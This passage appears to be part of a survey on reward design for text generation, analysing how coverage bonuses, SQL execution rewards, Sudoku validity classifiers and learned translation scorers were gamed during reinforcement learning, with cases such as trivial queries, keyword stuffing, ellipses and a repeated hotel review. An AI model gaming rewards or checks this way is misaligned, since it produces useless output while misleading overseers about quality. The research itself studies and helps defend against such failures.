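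The raters did not see the required concepts, so they couldn't give a sentence credit for including all of them. In one of the paper's examples, the apron and sausage prompt, the supervised model wrote "A man is cutting sausage on an apron in a kitchen", which makes reasonable sense but omits the required hat. After PPO the model wrote "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen", which includes the hat but makes less sense. The ratings suggest that extra coverage made the sentences slightly less sensible, but they can't show whether the extra coverage was worth it.

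In a further experiment, Ramamurthy and colleagues combined coverage with quality in a different way. They asked people to choose between pairs of sentences and trained a model to predict the choices. The new reward was

$$r = \text{METEOR} + \frac{\text{preference score}}{1 + m},$$

where $m$ is the number of missing concepts. One missing concept halves the preference score, and three missing concepts quarter it. Coverage earns nothing on its own in the second term, because it only determines how much of the quality score the model keeps. A list therefore gets no more from this term than the preference model thinks a list is worth. (That could be a poor guess, since the preference model learned from warm-started models, which rarely write lists.)

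People preferred the resulting sentences to those of a model trained on METEOR alone by a modest margin, 682 choices to 587 (about 54% to 46%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by missing concepts, because the METEOR-only model also lacked the preference score.

### Short texts and stuffed texts

Modern models rarely produce a bare list of words, but they can meet a list of requirements with very little text. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a model trained to write scientific abstracts that match specified attributes, such as the research area, the organism and the sample size. One output was a single sentence in the style of a "TL;DR" summary. It scored 8 out of 8, despite lacking the detail and style of an abstract, because the scorer checked each attribute separately. A checklist used as a reward has the same weakness if no item covers the text as a whole.

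Even without an explicit coverage bonus, models can learn to insert words that raise their reward. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), the reward came partly from a learned scorer with a mild bias towards sophisticated-sounding terms, and the model sometimes added such terms where they weren't needed. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a chat model put high-scoring technical and aerospace words into a largely meaningless answer. Nobody had chosen these words to reward, and the models found them by trial and error, so this kind of stuffing is harder to predict than the repetition of a required word like "dog".

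### When the answer should be a list

Precision fails on CommonGen because a sentence needs many words that aren't on the list. It works better when the correct output is itself a list, as in keyphrase generation, where a model reads a document and writes a few phrases that describe its main topics.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards*, wanted to correct a model that wrote too few phrases. On their largest dataset it produced 4.3 per document, while human labels averaged 5.3. If the model writes $N$ phrases, $c$ of them correct, and the document has $G$ labels, their reward is

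$$r = \begin{cases} c/G & \text{for } N < G, \\ 2c/(N+G) & \text{for } N \ge G. \end{cases}$$

The upper line is recall and the lower line is F1. The two are equal when $N = G$, so the reward doesn't jump at the switch. For a document with five labels, it compares with plain F1 as follows:

| Phrases written | Correct phrases | Plain F1 | Adaptive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
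| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Plain F1 makes it risky to continue after two safe phrases, because three wrong guesses cut the score from 0.57 to 0.40. Under the adaptive reward, those guesses do not lower the score, and one correct guess raises it to 0.60. Once the model has written five phrases, another phrase raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. The same rule applies to an extra word under ROUGE-L.

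The reward therefore encourages padding, but only up to the number of labels. In the paper's example about analyzing cancer scans, training increased the output from two phrases to five, and only one of the three new phrases matched a label. Chan and colleagues report better F-scores on five datasets, as one would hope from a reward based on F1, but those scores don't measure whether readers would find the unmatched phrases useful.

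A score for lists can fail to penalize padding. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name, in any words, the emotions of a person in a video. The reward compared the model's words with human labels and treated synonyms as the same emotion. Extra synonyms therefore didn't affect the score, but each additional word had some chance of matching a label. The model began to write long strings of emotion words.

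Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by one of three length penalties. With $N$ predicted words and $G$ labels, and $N$ larger than $G$, these were

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{N - G + 1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{G}{N}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log G}{\log N}.$$

None of the three penalties reduces the reward if $N$ is at most $G$. For a clip with three labels, a fourth word leaves 50% of the reward under $P_1$, 75% under $P_2$ and 79% under $P_3$. With six words, the shares are 25%, 50% and 61%. The logarithmic penalty, $P_3$, is meant to be the mildest, but if there is only one label, $\log G$ is zero and a single extra word removes the whole reward.

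All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. The score was 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with $P_3$, 67.79 with $P_2$ and 67.60 with $P_1$. Lian and colleagues preferred the milder $P_2$ and $P_3$ because $P_1$ also made the reward deteriorate. The drop in score is small, and some of it may not reflect worse answers, since the evaluation used the same kind of score that had rewarded padding.

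### Covering several documents evenly

A summary of several news reports should draw on all of them, but nobody supplies a list of required words. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2022), in *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization*, measured coverage by the phrases a summary shares with each source. For each document, they calculated the share of the summary's words that belong to such phrases. They then divided the mean of these shares by their standard deviation, which gives a high value $v$ when the summary draws on the documents evenly. The reward compares $v$ for the model's summary $y$ with $v$ for the reference $y^*$:

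$$r = \text{ROUGE-L} + \beta\,\frac{|y|}{|y^*|}\left(1 - \frac{v(y^*)}{v(y)}\right)$$

The factor $|y|/|y^*|$ is the length of the summary relative to the reference, and is meant to keep short summaries from getting unfairly high scores. The value of $\beta$ is 1.

Parnell and colleagues intended the bonus to favour summaries whose coverage is both high and even, but the formula for $v$ measures only evenness. A summary that shares 50%, 50% and 40% of its words with three documents has a $v$ of about 8.1. One that shares 10%, 10% and 8% has exactly the same $v$, because multiplying all the shares by the same number changes the mean and the standard deviation equally. The bonus also includes a length factor, so if a summary is more even than the reference, doubling its length without changing the shares doubles the bonus. Only the ROUGE-L term counteracts this, and typical ROUGE-L scores on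 their larger dataset were about 0.25.

They used RELAX, a less noisy relative of REINFORCE in which a small helper network learns to predict the reward. They kept training short, with about 1,000 examples and a low learning rate, and the model did not exploit these openings in any obvious way. Coverage rose for all the source documents and became more even. The table shows how the coverage bonus changed results on two news datasets.

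| Training | Multi-News ROUGE-L | Multi-News METEOR | WCEP ROUGE-L | WCEP METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 24.84 | 29.61 | 32.10 | 29.04 |
| RELAX on ROUGE-L | 24.99 | 29.98 | 33.13 | 30.57 |
| RELAX on ROUGE-L and coverage | 25.03 | 30.53 | 32.37 | 32.21 |

The bonus raised METEOR on both datasets, but on WCEP it removed three-quarters of the ROUGE-L gain. METEOR was not part of the reward, so its rise is some evidence of improvement. But METEOR favours recall, so it would tend to rise if the summaries simply included more material.

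Two further tests suggest that stronger optimisation would have done harm. With 2,000 training examples instead of 1,000, average ROUGE on the Multi-News validation set fell from 30.09 to 29.80, just below the 29.84 of the model before reinforcement learning. METEOR also fell below its starting level. When Parnell and colleagues doubled the size of the helper network, coverage rose from 0.485 to 0.504 while average ROUGE fell from 30.09 to 29.91. They suspect that the larger network followed the coverage part of the reward more closely than the ROUGE part. These changes in automatic scores are small, but they are consistent with the model starting to improve coverage at the expense of the rest of the reward.

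### Coverage when choosing a translation

Google's translation system of 2016 used coverage without training on it, through the length and coverage corrections to its beam search. Wu and colleagues scored each candidate translation by

$$s(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\big((5 + |y|)/6\big)^{\alpha}} + \beta \sum_i \log \min\Big(\sum_j a_{ij},\, 1\Big).$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention that the model gives to source word $i$ while writing output word $j$. A source word lowers the score if its total attention is below 1. The total is capped at 1, so translating a word twice does not raise the score further, like counting only first mentions in CommonGen. Unlike a coverage bonus alone, this score also includes the model's probability for the translation, which is very low for a list of disconnected words.

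Development-set BLEU rose from 30.3 to 31.4 with mild settings, $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$. With both at full strength, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, BLEU fell to 27.2, which is worse than using no correction.

For a 20-word translation, raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 shrinks the probability term to about a third of its size, and raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 makes the coverage term five times larger. Together, these changes make coverage count about 16 times as much relative to the model's probability. This probably explains much of the damage, along with the tendency of both corrections to favour longer translations. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the coverage term, but searching among a few candidates was enough to make too much weight on coverage harmful. Resetting the two numbers restores the old translations without retraining.

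### Rewards for translating terminology

A technical translator may rearrange a sentence freely but usually has to use the accepted term for a chemical or a machine part. In *TAT-R1*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) designed a reward for accepted terms and used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to translate between Chinese and English.

They had no list of terms, so they used nouns as a substitute. A word-alignment program matched each noun in the source with its counterpart in the reference and in the model's translation. The main coverage reward was

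$$R = \frac{\text{noun alignments shared with the reference}}{\text{source length} + \text{output length}}.$$

Li, Zheng and colleagues put the output length in the denominator to stop the model from gaming the reward with very long translations. If a 20-word translation of a 20-word sentence gets five nouns right, it scores 5/(20 + 20), or 0.125. Adding ten words that match nothing lowers the reward to 0.10. The researchers added this reward to COMET, a learned scorer for whole translations, along with a smaller reward for putting the nouns in the reference's order.

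Another small reward applied to the reasoning that the model writes before its translation. It measured the share of noun pairs for which both the source word and its translation appear in the reasoning. This coverage bonus has no length penalty, so a bare glossary would earn it in full. A glossary may be useful here, because it could help the model choose its terms and the reader never sees it. In the paper's examples, the reasoning without this reward said only that the model needed to translate the text accurately, while the reasoning with it discussed how to translate particular words.

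The terminology evaluation used 500 English–German sentence pairs. The training data did not include this language pair. Terminology accuracy is the share of source terms whose required translation appears in the output. COMETKiwi rates the whole translation without a reference translation.

| Training reward | Terminology accuracy | COMETKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53.29 | 67.05 | 25.87 |
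| COMET | 54.42 | 70.26 | 24.52 |
| COMET and BLEU | 54.91 | 66.49 | 27.37 |
| COMET and all noun rewards | 56.42 | 73.82 | 27.10 |

Adding the noun rewards raised terminology accuracy by two percentage points over training on COMET alone. Terminology accuracy is a coverage measure, so a model could raise it by stuffing in terms, but COMETKiwi also rose, which makes that unlikely. Adding BLEU instead raised terminology accuracy by only half a point and lowered COMETKiwi, and Li, Zheng and colleagues saw less fluent translations in their examples. Rewarding only the nouns left the model free to word the rest of the sentence differently from the reference.

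On ordinary translation between Chinese and English, the noun rewards raised BLEU by two to three points over COMET alone but slightly lowered COMETKiwi and XCOMET in both directions, by at most 0.8 points. Both metrics are closely related to the COMET reward, so they are not fully independent measures of quality, and the study had no human ratings.

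## Rewards for valid output in SQL queries and Sudoku grids

A parser, a compiler or the database itself can check whether a text obeys formal rules. Barring bugs, this check is always right, so a model can game it only by writing valid but useless text. Designers can also train a classifier on examples labelled valid or invalid, but a classifier can make mistakes, which lets a model also earn reward for text that breaks the rules.

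### Points for a query that runs

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, trained a network to turn questions about a table into SQL. In one example, the table lists players picked by Canadian football teams, and the question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?" The right query counts the rows where the college is York.

The conditions that select rows make up the query's WHERE clause, and they can come in any order. Maximum-likelihood training penalises a correct clause if its order differs from the reference. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained this clause by reinforcement learning, after a warm start, and used ordinary supervised training for the rest of the query. The reward was

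$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the query does not run,} \\ -1 & \text{if it runs and returns the wrong result,} \\ +1 & \text{if it runs and returns the right result.} \end{cases}$$

On the four rows of the football table that the paper prints, some possible conditions would earn the following:

| Condition | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `College = "York"` | 2 | +1 |
| `Pick # > 28` | 2 | +1 |
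| `Pick # > 0` | 4 | −1 |
| `CFL College = "York"` | error, no such column | −2 |

The condition `Pick # > 0` is true of every row and unrelated to the question, but a query that uses it earns one point more than a query that fails. A model could write a similar condition for almost any table and get the validity part of the reward without answering the question.

Whether this pays depends on how good the model is. Suppose a genuine attempt runs with probability $v$ and returns the right result with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

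$$p - (v - p) - 2(1 - v) = 2p + v - 2,$$

while the trivial query always earns −1. The attempt is better if $2p > 1 - v$. A model that is right 5% of the time and writes a broken query 20% of the time would expect −1.1 from trying, so it would do better with the trivial query. Zhong and colleagues' model was well past this point. Before reinforcement learning it already returned the right result for 57.1% of the test questions, and fewer than 5% of its queries were invalid.

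Reinforcement learning raised the share of queries that returned the right result to 59.4%. The share that exactly matched the reference query rose less, from 47.4% to 48.3%. Some gap is expected, because the reward accepts conditions in any order. But the reward also accepts `Pick # > 28`, which returns 2 by coincidence. Zhong and colleagues report both figures partly because, as they acknowledge, a query can return the right result without corresponding to the question. They don't say how many of the new right results were coincidences.

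### Partial credit for near misses

A reward based on results gives the same score to a query with one wrong column and a query that makes no sense. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, added partial rewards to tell them apart. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of language models for programming, on BIRD, a collection of questions about realistic databases. The reward was

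$$r = 3\,r_{\text{exec}} + 2\,r_{\text{judge}} + r_{\text{syntax}} + r_{\text{schema}} + r_{\text{ngram}} + r_{\text{format}}.$$

- $r_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the query returns the same result as the reference query.
- $r_{\text{judge}}$ is another language model's rating of a wrong query, from 0 to 1. Correct queries get 1 automatically.
- $r_{\text{syntax}}$ is 1 if the query runs.
- $r_{\text{schema}}$ compares the tables and columns in the query with those in the reference.
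- $r_{\text{ngram}}$ compares pairs of adjacent tokens in the two queries.
- $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the required places.

Both comparisons divide the number of items the two queries share by the number that appear in either, so naming every table in the database lowers the schema score. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) uses a simpler version that divides by the number of items in the reference. Extra names don't lower that score, which is also the weakness of a plain coverage bonus.

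Pourreza and colleagues chose the weights so that no wrong query could outscore a correct one. A correct query earns at least 6 points, from execution, the judge and syntax. A wrong query can earn at most 6, which requires a perfect rating from the judge and a perfect match on tables, columns and token pairs. The trivial query `SELECT 1` earns 2, for running and for its format. A query that resembles the reference but fails to run because of one misnamed column can earn more than that, so the partial rewards weaken the incentive to produce trivial queries.

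The model writes six queries for each question. When all six are wrong, the partial rewards alone determine which become more likely. The weights don't establish which wrong query should score higher, so one can outscore the others because its wording is closer to the reference.

Pourreza and colleagues added the rewards one at a time to a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives percentages on BIRD's development set.

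| Rewards | Queries that run | Token-pair overlap | Right results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 93.02 | 56.09 | 58.73 |
| Execution | 95.04 | 57.62 | 62.32 |
| Execution, syntax | 96.41 | 58.34 | 62.84 |
| Execution, syntax, schema | 95.76 | 58.34 | 63.10 |
| Execution, syntax, schema, n-gram | 96.80 | 62.26 | 63.75 |
| All, including the judge | 96.21 | 61.18 | 64.01 |

The execution reward alone raised the share of correct results by 3.6 points, and all the partial rewards together added another 1.7, or about 26 of the 1,534 questions. Each step gained between 4 and 10 questions, too few to show which rewards helped. With the syntax reward, 21 more queries ran but only 8 more returned the correct result. The n-gram reward raised overlap by almost 4 points and correct results by 0.65. This is some evidence that the model improved faster on the partial rewards than on the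 task. It is not evidence that the partial rewards did harm, since the share of correct results rose at every step.

The 14-billion-parameter version scored 65.31%, compared with 61.34% for OpenAI's o3-mini in the same set-up. As part of a larger system that writes several queries and picks one, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 72.78% on BIRD's test set.

### The case for a simpler reward

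Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, argue that elaborate rewards encourage gaming. Their reward is 1 for the right result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns the wrong result, and 0 otherwise. With the same $p$ and $v$ as before, a genuine attempt has a higher expected reward than the trivial query if $9p > 1 - v$. For the weak model that was better off with a trivial query under the Seq2SQL reward, the expected reward is now 0.125 for a genuine attempt and 0.1 for the trivial query.

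GRPO partly undoes this, because its standard form divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Yao and colleagues sample 16 queries per question. If 15 of them fail and one runs but returns the wrong result, that query gets an advantage of about 3.87. A correct query would get the same advantage if the other 15 failed. The validity bonus is therefore small only when the group also contains a correct query.

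Yao and colleagues also tried finer-grained rewards. They report that these made models "lazy", meaning the models settled for short-term rewards instead of getting the whole query right. They give no figures for this.

To test their reward against Reasoning-SQL's, they retrained the same 14-billion-parameter starting model on BIRD alone and compared its scores with the published ones. Their model scored 2.28 points higher on BIRD, 5.77 higher on Spider (an easier set of questions) and 2.07 higher on Spider-DK (a variant of Spider that requires domain knowledge).

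The lead on BIRD is partly a mistake. The 64.21 that Yao and colleagues give for Reasoning-SQL appears in the original paper as the score of an untrained model whose prompt contained examples of the learned reasoning style. The trained model scored 65.31, which cuts the lead to 1.18 points. The two groups also measured quite different scores for the starting model:

| Test | Reasoning-SQL, before → after training | Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, before → after training |
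|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 63.10 → 65.31 | 61.5 → 66.49 |
| Spider | 79.40 → 81.43 | 86.6 → 87.20 |
| Spider-DK | 71.40 → 73.03 | 73.6 → 75.10 |

On Spider, the starting model scored seven points higher in Yao and colleagues' tests than in Pourreza and colleagues', so the reward can't explain that lead. The simple reward produced a larger improvement on BIRD, a smaller one on Spider and about the same on Spider-DK. Other differences could also explain these results. The groups filtered their training data differently, and in a separate experiment Yao and colleagues gained 2.6 points on BIRD by changing only the prompt.

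The two papers show that a very simple reward can produce a strong system. The largest Arctic model reached 71.83% on BIRD's test set, the best result for a single model at the time. They also show that partial rewards don't necessarily lower accuracy, at least with Pourreza and colleagues' weights. They don't show which reward is better when everything else is equal.

Later results on partial credit are mixed. *Think2SQL* reports that a denser reward based on execution significantly outperformed binary rewards with Qwen3 models. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) worked with SPARQL, a query language for networks of linked facts, and tested rewards for similarity to the reference query along with a term for relative length. These rewards raised the execution score to 0.85 but lowered answer accuracy from 0.52 to 0.47 on questions about time and from 0.53 to 0.48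 on unfamiliar types of question. The results may differ because partial credit works better when it depends on what a query returns than on how closely its wording follows the reference.

Models can also game rewards that give partial credit. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) describes a reward that grows as a query retrieves more of the correct items. Unless such a reward also penalises extra items, a model can earn all the partial credit by returning the whole table.

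### Wrong queries that return the right rows

A wrong query can earn even the full reward by coincidence, as with `Pick # > 28`. If the football table had one more player from York, picked 26th, the right query would return 3 and the wrong one would still return 2. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) proposes checking for such coincidences by running each query on additional databases that the model never sees. This check cut the share of queries earning full reward from 54.1% to 1.9% among those designed to game the reward, and from 29.5% to 16.8% among those with ordinary bugs. It didn't reject any correct queries.

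In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that rewards based on results had an average false-positive rate of 32.8%. They added a check that the query is logically equivalent to the reference.

The reference can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues had SQL experts correct about 2,500 of BIRD's training examples. The experts found errors in 61% of the examples, and 52% of the reference queries were wrong. When the reference is wrong, a correct query usually gets no reward, while one that repeats the mistake gets the full reward. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 11 to 16% over training on the original BIRD data, much more than the partial rewards did in Reasoning-SQL.

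Some flaws in a query never affect its result on the training database. In *Reward Blindness*, Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a query that counts female students but needlessly includes a table of courses. It returns the right number, so it receives the same reward as a clean query, although it is slower and more likely to break if someone reorganises the database. They prove that training has no systematic tendency to remove an error if queries with and without it receive the same reward on average.

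They also simulated GRPO with a policy that consisted of two error rates, one for tables and one for conditions. When table errors never changed the result, their rate was still at its initial 20% after 2,000 steps, while the rate of condition errors, most of which did change the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%. When 30% of table errors changed the result, training reduced the table error rate to 5.4% after 500 steps.

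### A trained classifier for Sudoku grids

A valid Sudoku grid repeats no digit in any row, column or 3×3 box, and a few lines of code can check this exactly. Pang and colleagues instead rewarded a generator using a trained classifier, so that they could use the exact check to see how often the classifier was wrong. They wrote each grid row by row as a sequence of 81 numbers. The generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers and had to write the rest. Its reward was the classifier's estimated probability that the completed grid was valid.

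In the first experiment, the classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Pang and colleagues labelled 500 invalid grids (0.05% of the data) "valid" to imitate a systematic mistake by human annotators. These 500 were the only grids that ended in 7.

The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test grids from the same data. This test could not reveal the problem because invalid grids mislabelled in the test set were also labelled valid, so accepting them counted as correct. When Pang and colleagues tried 1,000 other complete but invalid grids ending in 7, the classifier accepted every one.

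During reinforcement learning the average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, when a reward that high should have meant more than 80%. About 85% of the outputs ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct reference outputs. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, completed 74.7% of its grids correctly.

The bad grids made up only one in 1,000 of the grids this generator imitated, so they did it little harm. Reinforcement learning made endings in 7 common because they were the easiest way to get a high reward. The generator only has to learn one number in one position to end a grid in 7, but it has to satisfy the rules for 27 rows, columns and boxes to complete a valid one.

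### Shortcuts without wrong labels

The second experiment had no mislabelled grids. The classifier learned from 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. The bottom row contained a repeated number in 99.9% of the invalid grids, which is about what chance would produce, since nine random digits are all different with probability $9!/9^9$, or about 0.1%. The classifier could therefore label nearly every grid correctly by checking only the bottom row for repeats, and it scored 99.9% on the test set.

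Pang and colleagues sorted the generator's outputs from the first 1,500 training steps by whether the last nine numbers contained a repeat:

| Last nine numbers | Valid grids | Average reward | Invalid grids | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 9,638 | 0.999 | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| With a repeat | 0 | – | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Only 6.6% of all these grids were valid, but their average reward was about 0.96. Removing a repeat from the bottom row of an invalid grid raised the reward by about 0.31 on average, even if the rest of the grid was still wrong. Correcting the rest as well added only another 0.016. Training therefore strongly rewarded fixing the bottom row but gave almost no extra reward for solving the whole puzzle.

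In the third experiment the labels were correct again, but all 400,000 of the classifier's training grids ended in 1. The classifier was 96.5% accurate on test grids, which also ended in 1. It wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in other digits. Its training data had not determined how it should classify grids with those other endings. Under reinforcement learning the reward again passed 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the completed grids were valid.

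The generator failed in all three experiments, although the classifiers' test accuracy ranged from 96.5% to 99.9%. Test accuracy measures performance on grids like those in the training data, but reinforcement learning changes which grids the classifier scores. A warm start and a KL penalty did not prevent the failures.

The models were small, with 43,000 parameters in the generator, and Pang and colleagues introduced the flaws deliberately. They also chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming. The experiments therefore show that a nearly perfect classifier can be a very bad reward, but not how often this happens in practice. Pang and colleagues found similar failures in translation and summarisation, where no exact check can replace the learned scorer.

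## Learned quality scorers as rewards in translation and question writing

Word overlap is a poor guide to quality, so researchers began to reward text generators with learned scorers, which can give a high score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference. According to Gehrmann, rewards that compared meaning instead of wording led to much less gaming. But learned scorers also make mistakes, which generators can learn to exploit during reinforcement learning.

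### How a learned scorer works

Developers build a learned quality scorer by training a pretrained language model to predict human judgements of texts. Depending on the project, people rate each text on a scale, mark the wrong words, or choose the better of two texts.

BLEURT, for example, starts from the language model BERT and compares a translation with the reference. COMET starts from a multilingual model and also reads the source sentence. Other scorers, known as quality estimation models, read only the source and the translation, so they need no reference. When the judgements are choices between two texts, $y$ and $y'$, developers often train the scorer $r$ so that

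$$P(y \text{ is better}) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}}$$

agrees with the choices. If one translation scores two points higher than another, the formula gives it an 88% chance of being the better one.

As with the Sudoku classifiers, a scorer's good accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that it will accurately judge the unusual texts produced during reinforcement learning. An error that is very rare at first can become common because training selects for it.

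Rare scoring errors can spread quickly during training. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes eight translations of each source sentence and trains on the one the scorer rates highest. Suppose the scorer is right about 99.5% of translations, but the other one in 200 has a flaw that makes it score higher than any correct translation. Then 3.9% of groups of eight contain a flawed translation, and the model trains on one each time. If the model then produced the flaw at that rate, it would train on flawed translations for 27% of sentences in the second round and 92% in the third. Real training moves more slowly because the model doesn't copy its training examples perfectly. But He and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which two kinds of error stayed rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surged.

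### Questions that point at the answer

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, trained a model that receives a passage and an answer from it, and has to write a question with that answer. They tried three rewards:

- A question-answering model tried to answer the generated question. The reward was the overlap between its answer and the intended one.
- A language model measured how predictable the question's wording was, as a stand-in for fluency.
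- A discriminator, a network trained to tell human-written questions from generated ones, estimated the probability that a person had written the question. In an adversarial version, the discriminator kept learning alongside the generator.

None of these networks was trained on ratings of questions, but each measured something a good question should have. Three people rated 300 questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer. The first three numeric columns show changes from the starting model. Lower perplexity means more predictable wording.

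| Reward | Answering score | Perplexity | BLEU | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Question answering | +3.9 | +226 | −4.5 | – | – |
| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | −1.9 | – | – |
| Both | +2.0 | −16.3 | −2.6 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Both, with adversarial discriminator | +1.3 | −6.2 | −2.4 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written questions | – | – | – | 4.67 | 4.72 |

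Each reward raised its target score, but human ratings fell. One passage traces Methodist beliefs to the church's founders, "especially john wesley and charles wesley (anglicans)", and the intended answer is the two Wesleys. The model with the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?" This is barely a question, but "anglicans" comes right after the two names in the passage, so it directs the question-answering model to the answer. The model with the language-model reward kept repeating "according to the writings of the church 's founders", presumably because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it starts repeating.

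These two models produced the most obvious failures, but the raters saw only questions from models trained with combined rewards. Those models wrote fuller sentences, such as "who are the writings of the church 's founders?", and still scored below the starting model.

The scores had some value as measures. Across all the rated questions, the answering score correlated with relevance at 0.439, and the language-model score correlated with fluency at 0.355. Both were good at identifying the worst questions but poor at separating mediocre ones from good ones. Hosking and Riedel suggest using the scores to filter questions after generation, so that the generator cannot learn to exploit their weaknesses.

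### Ellipses, repetition and two-word summaries

Scorers trained on human judgements of the task itself should be harder to game. Pang and colleagues tried three such scorers on real text, in addition to their Sudoku classifiers, which failed as rewards despite test accuracies above 96%.

The first scorer was trained on Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors. For each token of a new translation, it estimated the probability that the token was free of errors, and the reward was the sum of these estimates. Experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in the data as free of errors, so an ellipsis earned almost a full point wherever the translator put it. By the end of training, more than three-quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU on the development set was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never rose above 21.0 in any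 run with this reward.

In another run the model favoured the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the scorer's data but carried no error mark in about 95% of its appearances. In a sentence about Zika transmission, the model wrote that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence", where the reference had "have reported the evidence". In a third run it favoured "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such token would only lead the model to favour another, perhaps one harder to notice.

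The experts' marks were probably right in most cases. Translation systems had used ellipses and "conduct" mainly where they belonged, so the scorer's training data contained few examples of them in the wrong place. The scorer could therefore learn to treat these tokens as correct in any context.

The second experiment used a small version of BLEURT to train a German–English translator. The model's BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5. Pang and colleagues found that translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens became more repetitive as BLEURT rose. One translation repeated "and then, you know" again and again.

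Of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data, only 58 repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences, and only about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. During reinforcement learning, long translations with more than 40% repetition received an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%, so repetition didn't lower the reward. Stronger KL penalties didn't remove the problem. However, the analysis covers only very long sentences, and Pang and colleagues report no human ratings, so the BLEURT gain may reflect real improvement on sentences of ordinary length.

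The third scorer judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The task was to summarise a group of articles using only claims that every article supported. The classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time, but its training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. With this classifier as the reward, over 90% of the model's summaries had at most two tokens. Summaries that short contain almost nothing that could be unfaithful, and the reward did not penalise omissions.

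### One hotel review for a thousand sentences

*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much more severe failure of BLEURT. They used minimum risk training to train translation systems on each of six automatic scores in turn, and checked each system with the other scores. Training on BLEURT did little harm when the target language was English, but it collapsed for English–German and English–Chinese.

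The English–German system learned to translate unrelated sentences as the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "helphelpful"). Two versions that differ by one capital letter accounted for 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT had risen by 15% and BLEU had fallen to zero. The review scores 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference is "123" and 0.90 when it is "a".

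Yan and colleagues trace the review to the translation data, which contained many similar sentences about clean rooms and friendly staff, so the translator could easily produce such text. They suspect that BLEURT did not penalise it because BLEURT's training data came from similar sources. Training with BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, led the German–English system to write "Mallorca!" a dozen times or more instead of a translation.

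Adding the likelihood loss on reference translations prevented the collapse, and so did combining BLEURT with a second scorer. The authors acknowledge that their method finds a flaw in one score only when the other scores don't share it.

### Translations in the wrong language

Reference translations are scarce for many languages, which makes quality estimation models attractive as rewards. He et al. tested several and found two common errors that earned high scores. Given a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, a reference-free version of COMET gave 2.84 points to a correct English translation. It gave 5.60 to a translation that added five invented rules about responsible drinking, and 4.58 to a translation into German.

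The damage was worst for a 1.3-billion-parameter model translating between English, Ukrainian and Czech. After training, its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4, largely because it wrote in the wrong language. Yet its score on the usual reference-based COMET, meant as an independent check, rose from 71.2 to 73.6. When He and colleagues rejected every candidate in the wrong language or of implausible length, BLEURT rose to 65.9 instead.

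Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found the same weaknesses in two newer scorers, xCOMET and MetricX. They wanted to improve translation into poorly served languages using only untranslated text, so they too had to do without references. xCOMET scores go up to 100, and MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. Their examples include these failures:

- A Korean translation, when the task was to translate English into Chinese, scored 97.90 on xCOMET and −2.36 on MetricX.
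- An English paraphrase of an English source, with no translation at all, scored −0.66 on MetricX.
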